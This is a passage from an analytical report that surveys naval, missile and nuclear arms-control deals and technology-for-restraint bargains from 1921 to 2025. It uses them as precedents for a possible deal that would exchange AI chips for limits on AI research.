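| United States | 41 | 20 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 23 | 10 | 315,000 |

The United States gave up a great deal relative to Britain, going from a lead of 18 ships to a deficit of two. It did rather well relative to Japan, with twice as many capital ships under the treaty, compared with about 1.8 times as many without it.

The 41 ships were also partly hypothetical. Thomas Buckley, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer, argues that the United States gave up only potential supremacy, because actual supremacy would have required Congress and the public to support the spending and rivals to let it pull ahead. Harding did intend to build if the talks failed. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that if the others refused and wanted a race, they would get one. John Maurer, in the same book, thinks the offer was partly meant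 to win congressional support for more building if Britain and Japan turned it down.

The United States gave up little by agreeing to the fortification freeze, for similar reasons. Hughes accepted it because he believed Congress would refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan valued the freeze highly because, without those bases, an American fleet would struggle to fight in the western Pacific at the start of a war. This resembles the kind of exchange Tollison and Willett described.

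The conference fits both versions of the chip bargain. Japan, the trailing state, accepted a lower limit in return for a concession it wanted. The United States, which led in shipbuilding capacity, gave up part of its prospective lead in exchange for limits that bound everyone.

Timing helped. Japan refused to scrap the battleship *Mutsu*, which was almost finished, so the others let it keep the ship and took two extra ships each in compensation. Maurer thinks that after another year of building, many more ships would have been near completion, and governments might no longer have had the political will to scrap them. The same reasoning favours agreeing on a research trigger well before either side is close to meeting it.

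Both sides delivered their concessions quickly. The powers had to make the ships on the scrap list unfit for war within six months after the treaty took effect, and destroy or permanently convert them within eighteen. The treaty had no verification procedure, and Buckley reports large and small violations, most of the serious ones occurring in the 1930s.

#### How Japan left

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and it did not limit submarines. Britain and Japan soon had large cruiser programmes. Japan also developed big, fast submarines that could wear down an American fleet on its way across the Pacific. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty let Japan exceed the 10:10:6 ratio in these smaller classes. Several American senators thought the delegation should have responded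 by threatening to end the fortification freeze, which would have turned the original link into a snapback. President Hoover's administration did not make that threat because it was by then very keen to have a treaty.

Opposition inside the Japanese navy had started at once. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Kato Kanji was heard shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." In February 1923, Japan adopted a new defence policy that named the United States as its main hypothetical enemy. Kato Tomosaburo, who had overruled Kanji and was already ill, died that August.

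In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, in breach of the Nine-Power Treaty, but the naval limits stayed in force. Negotiators had reached the naval and political agreements together but had written them as separate treaties, and no clause in the naval treaty released the other parties if Japan broke its promises about China. The repeated-game argument for linkage assumes that a party that cheats on one issue loses cooperation on both. Britain and the United States did not impose that penalty on Japan.

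Japan announced in December 1934 that it would end the naval treaty, which the treaty allowed with two years' notice. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explains that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system. An American telegram from that month, in the State Department's records, acknowledged that Japan had a legal right to leave but said it had acted illegally in violating the Nine-Power Treaty.

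At a final conference in London, Japan proposed the same upper limit for every country's fleet. Davis, who chaired the American delegation, replied in January 1936 that equal fleets would not give equal security, because geography already gave some countries a better defence (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). Japan withdrew from the conference, and the existing limits lapsed at the end of the year.

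Britain then suggested renewing the fortification freeze alone. The Americans in the conversation Pell recorded opposed this. Norman Davis called the freeze "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had already broken in several places. He thought the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability and had got extreme instability instead. Another official argued that the freeze had been an American concession and that it made no sense to grant it again without getting something in return.

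Historians disagree about how much the package achieved. Bruce Berkowitz argues that tight budgets would have limited battleship building anyway. Maurer answers that most participants expected any agreement to permit substantial new building, as the later nuclear agreements did. Buckley credits the political treaties for what the package achieved and argues that the later conferences failed because they left such terms out. The 1930 treaty is some evidence against that view, since it had no political terms and all three main naval powers ratified it. The Depression, the war in China and the rise of the military in Tokyo would also have strained a better-designed settlement. Linking bases to ships probably got Japan to sign, but it did little to keep Japan in once its government no longer shared Tomosaburo's aims.

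### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1969–72

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. The Soviet Union was quickly adding long-range missiles, and the United States was starting to build Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system meant to shoot down incoming warheads. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted Safeguard to stop small or accidental launches and above all to protect American missile silos, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. They worried most about Soviet missiles, while Moscow worried about American missile defence.

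Moscow therefore proposed an agreement on ABMs alone. US National Security Council staff wrote in 1972 that such an agreement would have left out the Soviet Union's "most dangerous and dynamic programs". If the talks did cover offensive weapons, Moscow wanted them to include American aircraft based abroad. By late 1970 the negotiations had almost stopped.

Washington had two reasons to insist on limiting missile defences and offensive missiles together. A state that expects its rival to intercept some of its missiles has a reason to build more, so a limit on defences makes a limit on missiles easier to accept. Conceding missile defence first would also have left Washington with little to offer in exchange for a missile freeze.

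Kissinger got around the deadlock by negotiating privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) recounts that in January 1971 Kissinger offered to accept an ABM agreement if Moscow would keep working on limits for offensive weapons and start no new intercontinental missiles in the meantime. In an understanding of 20 May 1971, the two sides agreed to deal with ABMs and offensive weapons together.

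Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two defended areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the United States with 1,054. The United States accepted the lower number partly because it was ahead in bombers and in warheads per missile, which the agreement did not limit.

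The United States had therefore made a concession that was permanent on paper in exchange for a temporary Soviet one. American negotiators tried to make up for this by declaring that a failure to agree on fuller offensive limits within five years could be a reason to leave the ABM Treaty. The five years passed without those limits, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it left for reasons that had more to do with new missile threats than with the old bargain. A chip deal could likewise exchange a permanent transfer for a temporary promise, and a threat to withdraw is unlikely to correct that mismatch if the state making the threat would rather stay.

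The freeze also pushed competition towards warheads, which it did not cover. Both countries put more warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads rose steeply while the number of launchers stayed the same.

People still dispute whether Safeguard worked as a bargaining chip, meaning a weapon that a state builds partly to trade away. Kenneth Rush, the deputy defence secretary, called it a "catalyst" for the agreements. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that covered only ABMs, which supports his view because it suggests that Soviet leaders cared a good deal about stopping American missile defence and would make concessions to do so.

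On the other side, Congress was already cutting back the missile defence system. Nixon had wanted 12 sites, the National Security Archive notes, but influential scientists doubted that the system would work, and in 1969 a Senate attempt to kill it failed on a tied vote. Congress would soon pay for only a few sites. The United States had itself proposed deep limits on missile defence in 1970. Moscow could have waited for Congress to end the system without making any concessions in return.

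The Soviet Union did not wait, perhaps because it could not be sure what Congress would do, or because it feared what American engineers might build next. Safeguard probably did help Washington get the freeze, which was short and had large gaps. The American concession was also worth less than it looked. The United States finished only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and took it out of service in early 1976 after a few months of full operation.

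Bargaining chips can also become too popular at home to trade. Kissinger supported long-range cruise missiles in the early 1970s partly so the United States could trade them away in the next round of talks. But the Pentagon came to value the missiles and resisted strict limits on them.

### Vietnam, emigration and Afghanistan

SALT I linked two parts of one military balance. Nixon and Kissinger also tried a much wider linkage in 1969, hoping to tie progress on arms control to Soviet help with Vietnam and the Middle East.

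Moscow mostly refused to trade on those terms. The arms talks opened without a settlement in Vietnam. In May 1972, two weeks before the summit that was to conclude SALT I, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading supplies. Brezhnev still received him in Moscow. Neither government was willing to lose the arms agreement over Vietnam, which made it hard for either to threaten to abandon it. An American threat to stop selling chips would be more believable in this respect, because the United States would give up less by carrying it out.

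Trade was a more practical concession for Washington to offer. In October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement under which the Soviet Union would pay part of its wartime debt and the United States would cut tariffs on Soviet goods to the rates it charged most other countries. Congress had to approve the tariff cut, and Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow had just introduced a heavy tax on educated emigrants, most of whom were Jews, and the proposal drew wide support.

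Kissinger had preferred to raise emigration in private, with some success. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left the country that year. In October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters meant to settle the matter, and Jackson then announced publicly that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denied giving any such assurance. Congress also capped new government-backed loans to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, so Moscow would get less money for a larger and more public concession. The Jackson–Vanik amendment became law in January 1975, and within two weeks Moscow renounced the trade agreement.

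Critics of the amendment often point out that Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 in 1975. But it had already fallen to about 21,000 in 1974, before the law passed, and it reached 51,000 in 1979 with the law still in force. Emigration seems to have followed the general state of US-Soviet relations more closely than the amendment. The amendment's damage to the trade deal is clearer, and a president who offered China chips could run into the same difficulty if Congress added conditions on human rights or Taiwan after the negotiators had agreed on terms.

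The next arms treaty, SALT II, ran into trouble over Soviet conduct elsewhere, which its negotiators had kept out of the treaty. President Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It set equal ceilings, at first 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, and limited how many could carry multiple warheads. Carter's administration argued that the treaty served American interests whatever the Soviet Union did elsewhere. Many senators disagreed, and ratification was already in doubt when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never came to a vote.

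Both countries nevertheless said they would keep to the main limits, and for several years they largely did. The invasion had destroyed the treaty's chance of ratification, but each side still preferred the limits to an open arms race. The United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits in late 1986, after accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty, 1986–87

In the 1980s the Soviet Union insisted on a package deal. President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down missiles, partly from space. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to stop it. Reagan wanted to keep it and to remove Soviet intermediate-range missiles, chiefly the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe.

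When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing to halve their long-range arsenals and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev would accept both steps only if the United States confined research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles from the package in February 1987. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom he had recently released from internal exile, had argued publicly that month for dropping the link to SDI. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country's inspectors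 had watched the other's missiles being destroyed.

SDI was an added issue of the kind Sebenius described, and at Reykjavik it blocked a possible deal on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan cared more about SDI than about anything Gorbachev offered for it, so linking the missile deal to SDI only delayed the part on which they agreed. Dropping the link did not settle the dispute over SDI, and the larger cuts in long-range weapons had to wait until 1991.

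Another explanation is that NATO's deployment of its own missiles produced the treaty. In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless talks made this unnecessary. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union gave up its own, and Moscow refused. NATO began to deploy the missiles, and in 1987 Moscow accepted much the same terms. People who want more pressure on China before any concession can cite this example.

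The sequence of events supports part of that claim. Until late 1983, a deal would have required the Soviet Union to destroy existing missiles in return for NATO cancelling a planned deployment, and mass protests in Western Europe gave Moscow some hope of stopping that deployment without making concessions. Once NATO deployed its missiles, Moscow lost that hope and NATO had something to trade.

But deployment did not produce a treaty by itself. The Soviets first responded by walking out of the talks in November 1983, and the talks did not resume until the month in 1985 when Gorbachev came to power. He wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, goals his predecessors had not pursued in the same way. The United States also made a concession under the treaty by destroying every missile it had deployed under the plan. The deployment was probably necessary for a treaty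 on these terms, but the change of leader looks at least as important.

Maurer likens Reagan's 1981 offer to Harding's 1921 offer. Both presidents made a sweeping proposal that many expected the other side to reject, and a rejection would have helped them win support for building more weapons. Both proposals eventually became treaties. A government that offers limits on AI research mainly to make its rival look unreasonable might also find that the rival accepts.

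### How chips differ from ships and missiles

The links that worked best joined limits that affected the same military balance, so that one limit made the other easier to accept. Japan could accept fewer ships if the American fleet had no strong bases nearby, and a missile force could stay smaller if it faced no defences. Demands about Vietnam and emigration had no such connection to the agreements they were attached to. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, and SDI is an exception, since missile defence was closely related to missiles and the link still failed.

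Chips and research limits are also closely connected, but this connection works against the deal, because the more chips the trailing state has, the more it gives up by limiting its research. A concession closer to the Washington package would make the trailing state feel safer while it stayed behind. For example, the leading state could also slow its own research.

In all of these arms agreements, the parties gave up weapons or plans for weapons, and none directly strengthened another. The Five-Power Treaty forbade its members to give or sell warships to any foreign navy. In a chip deal, the leading state would strengthen its rival, so deals that exchanged technology for restraint are a closer precedent on this point.

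Hughes and Nixon were also trading away programmes that Congress was reluctant to fund, so they gave up little. American technology companies pay for most of the country's AI data centres and expect to profit from them, so a president could not assume that the compute lead would shrink without a deal. Selling chips would also bring in revenue, unlike scrapping battleships, and chipmakers would lobby for the sales to continue even if the other side stopped complying.

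The weapons in these cases were also easier to count than chips. A battleship took years to build in a known shipyard, and by the 1970s satellites could photograph missile silos. The INF Treaty needed inspectors at bases and factories, but they were looking for a few types of large object with no civilian use. Chips are small and number in the millions, and a data centre can switch from serving ordinary customers to running automated researchers within hours.

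Even when agreements limited objects that were easy to count, countries shifted their competition to whatever was left out, first cruisers and submarines and later extra warheads. In AI, competition could shift to better training methods, which get more out of the same chips and don't show up in satellite photographs.

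## Technology access given in return for restraint

Since the 1960s, the United States and its partners have several times offered other countries restricted technology or trade in return for restraint over weapons. Unlike the naval and missile treaties, these deals made the recipient more capable, and in some cases may have made it better at what it had promised not to do.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

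The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the largest of these bargains. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they don't divert nuclear material from civil uses. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

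Under the treaty, a state promises restraint and gains access to the technology when it joins, with no set order of steps, and both last as long as it remains a member. It can leave on three months' notice, and its engineers keep whatever they have learned.

Critics complain that Article IV rewards states with skills that are useful for making weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and plutonium recovered from spent fuel can be used in either. Critics often cite India's nuclear test of 1974, although India never joined the treaty. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had agreed in the 1950s to supply for peaceful purposes. After the test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and became much more reluctant to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. Many developing countries objected that the suppliers were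 taking back part of what Article IV had promised.

Political scientists disagree about how much harm was done by giving countries civil nuclear technology. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that energy programmes rarely lead to bombs, partly because they make a weapons effort easier to notice and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

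The treaty's overall record is good. Almost every country has joined, and North Korea is the only one that joined without nuclear weapons and later built them. Article IV may explain little of this, since most members did not want a bomb and many relied on American protection. The inspections also had a serious gap. Until 1991, inspectors looked mainly at sites that members had declared, and they missed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member country.

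Nuclear suppliers settled on selling reactors and fuel but withholding the plants that make the fuel. A chip seller could similarly supply chips but withhold the machines that make them. However, spent fuel from a power reactor can't be used in a bomb until a separate plant has reprocessed it, while a chip can run prohibited research the day it arrives.

### Satellite launches and Chinese missile exports

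The United States tried a smaller exchange with China in the 1990s. Kan's (2003) report for Congress, *China*, traces it to 1988, when the Reagan administration agreed to let China launch American-built satellites on Long March rockets. The United States suspended exports of the satellites after Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, but the president could waive the suspension case by case. By 1998, Presidents Bush and Clinton had issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects.

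Washington could therefore grant the reward one satellite at a time. Each launch could be worth $40 million to $100 million, according to *U.S. Renews Effort to Bring China into Missile Control Regime* (Diamond, 1998).

In return, Washington wanted China to stop selling missiles and missile parts, chiefly to Pakistan and Iran. It used the standard of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among supplier countries that dates from 1987 and that China had not joined. The regime restricts missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Its strictest controls apply to Category I, which covers complete missiles and their major subsystems. Category II covers other components and technology.

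#### Three pledges

In May 1991, President Bush imposed sanctions because China had sent Pakistan technology for the M-11, a short-range missile. The sanctions blocked satellite licences. China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and Bush lifted the sanctions in March 1992. According to persistent reports, China then shipped complete M-11s to Pakistan that November.

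The Clinton administration concluded in August 1993 that China had again sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan, and it imposed similar sanctions on 11 Chinese companies. In October 1994 China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles of the restricted size, and the United States lifted the sanctions within a month.

In its third pledge, on 21 November 2000, China said it would not help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and that it would publish a list of missile-related goods that needed an export licence. Less than an hour later, as Scoblic (2000) recounted in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, the State Department announced that it would again process applications to launch satellites in China, which it had stopped doing in February. It also waived the sanctions that China faced for past transfers to Pakistan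 and Iran.

China's pledges became more specific over time, and American officials counted that as progress. But each time, the United States made concessions in return for restraint it thought it had already secured. In 1994 and 2000, those concessions included forgiving what China had done since its previous promise.

The two governments also disagreed about what China had promised. The MTCR consists of general guidelines and an annex listing the controlled items. A 1996 State Department fact sheet described China as committed to both. But a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted only the guidelines (Kan 2012, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*). Without the annex, China could sell many components and still say it was keeping its word.

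China's compliance also differed between complete missiles and components. Diamond (1998) reported in *House Seeks to Limit Space Cooperation with China* that American officials agreed in 1998 that China had sold no complete missiles or major subsystems since its 1994 pledge. Chinese companies, however, reportedly went on supplying components and technology to Iran and Pakistan. A complete missile is easy to identify, but many components also have civilian uses. A limit on automated AI research would be much more like a limit on components than a limit on complete missiles.

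#### The offer China refused

In March 1998 the Clinton administration sought a much broader commitment from China, on terms set out in a leaked White House memo. China would stop exporting anything on the Missile Technology Control Regime's list to countries outside the regime, set up effective export controls and end all help for Iran's ground-to-ground missiles. In return, the United States would support Chinese membership of the regime, replace the case-by-case waivers with a blanket waiver, and raise the number of American satellites that China could launch.

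China refused. An American official told Diamond that Beijing valued the political influence its missile trade brought and had long objected to suppliers' cartels. Beijing also complained that the United States sold missiles and long-range fighter-bombers to whichever countries it liked.

The money on offer was modest. China made four commercial launches in 1998, which at the going rate would have earned it between $160 million and $400 million. A larger quota could have raised that, but the objections the official described were mostly political, so more money might not have been enough. Access to advanced chips is probably worth far more to China today, but a demand to limit AI research would also restrict something Beijing values more than missile sales to Pakistan.

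#### How Congress withdrew the payment

In April 1998 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes. After a Chinese rocket exploded in February 1996 and destroyed a Loral satellite, the companies had allegedly given China their findings on the cause without a licence.

This mattered because satellite launchers and missiles have much in common. The CIA compared them in 11 categories of technology and equipment and found that six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. Advice that makes a launcher more reliable can therefore make a missile more reliable too.

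How much China gained is disputed. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that the companies had improved the reliability of Chinese rockets and passed on information useful for future missiles. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought that any such help had improved China's missiles "only incrementally". After failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 27 consecutive successful launches through the end of 2002. That record is consistent with American help, but Loral maintained that Chinese engineers had found the fault, a defective solder joint, by themselves. Loral later paid $20 million in a civil settlement with the US government, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty.

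The allegations turned Congress against the exchange. In May 1998 the House voted 417 to 4 for a non-binding amendment that opposed new space agreements with China and urged the administration to stop using space cooperation as an incentive. It also voted 364 to 54 to ban all satellite exports to China.

The final law, passed that autumn, was milder. It moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, which treated satellites as munitions. It also required the president to certify in advance that any export of missile equipment or technology to China would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or launchers. Clinton "strongly opposed" the transfer of licensing but signed the defence bill that contained it.

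China got very little for its pledge of November 2000, because Washington had promised only to process licence applications, not to approve them. In September 2001 the new Bush administration sanctioned a Chinese company for sending missile technology to Pakistan, which effectively blocked satellite exports for two years. Sanctions on the arms maker NORINCO in September 2003 blocked them for another two years. China made one commercial launch in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002.

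Beijing nevertheless published the promised export list in August 2002, two months before a summit with President George W. Bush. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but members had still not admitted it by 2012. China therefore took its most concrete step towards the regime's rules when the satellite launches offered in return had practically disappeared. Better relations with Washington may have mattered more to it than the launches did. The new rules did not end the dispute over Chinese exports, since the Bush administration sanctioned Chinese organisations on 20 occasions for transfers related to missiles or chemical weapons.

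At first, the American companies that benefited from the launches made it harder for the government to withhold approval for them. Hughes's chief executive lobbied against the 1993 sanctions, and Loral's chairman was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, which later made Clinton's waivers look suspect. After the rules tightened, the industry's trade association complained that the American share of orders for large communications satellites had fallen from 76 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2000. It blamed the State Department's licensing, although worldwide demand was also weakening by then.

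### Russia and India's rocket engines

In 1993, Russia agreed to stop transferring rocket technology to India in return for American space business. Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Russian space programme, had agreed in 1991 to supply the Indian Space Research Organisation with cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and to teach it to make them. Reports at the time valued the contract at about $350 million, while The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) puts it at $120 million.

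India wanted Russian rocket engines for launching satellites. American officials feared that the technology would also help India build long-range missiles, and in May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on the Russian seller, Glavkosmos, and the buyer, the Indian Space Research Organisation. A year later the United States threatened further sanctions, but it also offered Russia the chance to launch American commercial satellites and join the space station programme.

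Russia accepted in July 1993. It froze the contract, agreed to renegotiate it and promised to meet the MTCR's rules. It could still sell India finished engines, but not the know-how or production equipment. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that an engine without the technology might sell for only $2 million or $3 million (*Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India*, 1993). India eventually agreed to take seven such engines (*Rocket Engines to India*, The Moscow Times). At those prices they would have cost at most $21 million, or 6 per cent of the reported contract, so nearly all the contract's value was in learning to make them.

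Russia did well out of the exchange. It had said that changing the contract would cost it $400 million, and the United States agreed to pay the same amount for space station cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reported that Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told the Russian parliament that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India.

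Russia's access to the launch market came with quotas that the United States could adjust. *Russia's Missile Industry and U.S. Nonproliferation Options* (Mizin, 1998) notes that a 1993 agreement allowed Russia nine launches into high orbit, and that a 1996 agreement raised the limit to between 16 and 20 by the end of 2000. Russian companies earned $700–800 million from launches in 1997.

The deal had no inspectors, so Washington relied on Russia's new export controls and on its own intelligence. Some know-how had already gone to India. Glavkosmos said it had handed over about 80 per cent of the technology, though an American diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that India could not complete the engines without the rest (*Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*).

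India's later progress supports the diplomat's view. The head of its space agency predicted that engineers would reproduce the engine by 1997, using drawings and data they had already received, but they did not fly one successfully until January 2014. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) describes many failed tests, including a fire that destroyed the first complete Indian-built engine in 2000. Other problems contributed to the delay, and the agency's own scientists had privately expected the work to take at least ten years. Still, withholding the last part of a difficult technology seems to have delayed India considerably.

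#### When the payer came to need the deal

Russian companies went on to help Iran's missile programme, and the Clinton administration sanctioned ten Russian organisations for it, but not the Russian space agency or the main station contractors. Mizin, who worked for Russia's foreign ministry, argued that the worst risk came from small, struggling firms that had won no foreign contracts. If Mizin was right, the payment restrained the companies that received it but had little effect on the rest of the industry.

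Congress tried to use the station payments to stop Russia's help for Iran. A March 2000 law barred NASA from making extra payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was preventing transfers to Iran and that its space agency had made none for a year. The president never made that certification.

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, NASA grounded the rest of the fleet, and American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian spacecraft. Enforcing the law would have cut off their access, so in November 2005 Congress changed it to allow payments to Russia until 2012. The United States had lost much of its ability to punish Russia by withholding business. If American chip companies came to depend on Chinese orders, a threat to stop supplying China could become less effective in the same way.

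### North Korea's Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but by the early 1990s inspectors suspected it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The United States considered military action before the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

North Korea promised to freeze a working reactor, a partly built plant for extracting plutonium and two larger reactors under construction, and eventually dismantle them all. In return, an international consortium would give it two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

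The agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreed Framework* (1994), spread the concessions over time. North Korea had one month to complete the freeze, under IAEA monitoring. Oil deliveries began within three months. Once a significant part of the reactor project was complete, North Korea had to let inspectors resolve questions about its past plutonium before it would receive the key nuclear components. It would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were complete. Each side therefore held back something valuable, as in the tranche examples from bargaining theory.

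North Korea's freeze took effect on time and held for eight years, but the reactors and fuel promised in return ran late almost from the start. Clinton had written to North Korea's leader that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange them, but he could not spend money without Congress. Republicans won control of both houses within three weeks of the signing, and many of them disliked the deal.

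The consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), was soon short of money. The Arms Control Association's *'Canning,' Fuel Deliveries On Track in North Korea* reports that KEDO finished its 1997 oil deliveries two months late, partly because North Korea lacked good facilities for unloading and storing the oil. According to the record of a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing, KEDO owed $47 million from earlier years and had delivered only 152,000 tons of that year's oil. Congress had provided $38 million, plus $10 million that depended on contributions from other countries.

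The reactors were much further behind. KEDO's *LWR Turnkey Contract* dates the first excavation for the buildings to September 2001 and the pouring of the reactor foundations to August 2002, a few months before 2003, when both reactors were supposed to be ready. North Korea repeatedly complained about the delay and demanded compensation for the lost electricity. Its own disputes with South Korea and the project's workforce had also slowed the work.

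In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly developing uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework did not freeze any enrichment plant, but it committed North Korea to an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment. KEDO stopped its oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003 and restarted its reactor. KEDO formally ended the reactor project in May 2006, citing North Korea's failure to take the required steps, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon that October.

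Each side blamed the other for the collapse. Defenders of the deal point out that North Korea built up no new plutonium from those plants for eight years, and that the two larger reactors decayed and never operated. Critics reply that North Korea used those years to pursue enrichment in secret. Both accounts are accurate. It is less clear whether building the promised reactors on time would have made any difference, because North Korea may have wanted a second route to the bomb anyway.

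A chip seller could avoid KEDO's construction delays because it can ship processors in weeks. But the seller could still depend on a legislature that had not approved the deal, and a buyer that had already frozen its research would have few ways to speed up delivery.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) set the most exact limits. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges, out of the roughly 19,000 it had installed. It also agreed to remove the core of an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium.

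Iran mainly received sanctions relief, including the right to sell more oil and to use funds frozen abroad. The relief also covered some restricted goods, including passenger jets. Iran's national airline ordered 180 from Airbus and Boeing, and needed American licences even for the Airbus jets because they contained American parts.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to remove centrifuges and ship nearly all its enriched uranium abroad before the main sanctions ended. They ended in January 2016, on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done so. Further relief was to follow after eight and ten years. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment sites.

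Negotiators designed the snapback clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal for an Iranian breach. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council of significant non-performance of commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but in this vote a veto would end the sanctions relief, so neither could stop the sanctions from returning by itself.

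The United States committed the first major breach of the Iran nuclear deal when President Trump withdrew in May 2018. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. President Obama had made the deal as a political commitment, not a treaty, and most members of both houses of Congress had opposed it. Trump could restore American sanctions without anyone else's consent. The United States revoked the aircraft licences, and Iran kept the three Airbus jets it had already received.

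Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, hoping that European governments could protect its trade. It then exceeded the limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, but most Security Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, two months before it expired, and UN sanctions returned in late September. The clause worked as designed legally, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The returned sanctions did not bring Iran back to the deal's limits. American sanctions had already taken away most of the trade that the deal had promised, so Iran had little left to lose. By then Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and had restricted inspections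 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June.

### What went with success

The five deals differed in what each side gave, in what order, and in how anyone could check.

| | Promise | Payment | Order of steps | Checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | No nuclear weapons | Civil nuclear technology | Both begin on joining | IAEA inspections, at first mainly of declared sites | Held for nearly all members |
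| China, satellites | No exports of certain missiles, later no help in developing them | Licences for American satellites, relief from sanctions | Sanctions, then a pledge, then relief | American intelligence | Sales of whole missiles apparently stopped; sales of parts continued |
| Russia, rocket engines | No know-how for India | $400 million, satellite launches, a place in the space station | Contract frozen, then payment | American intelligence, Russian export controls | Transfer stopped; other firms helped Iran |
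| North Korea | Freeze, then dismantle, plutonium plants | Fuel oil and two reactors | Freeze first, then payment in stages | IAEA inspectors at the frozen sites | Freeze held for eight years, then collapsed |
| Iran | Limits on enrichment and plutonium | Relief from sanctions, in stages | Iran acted first | Daily IAEA access | Iran complied until after the United States left |

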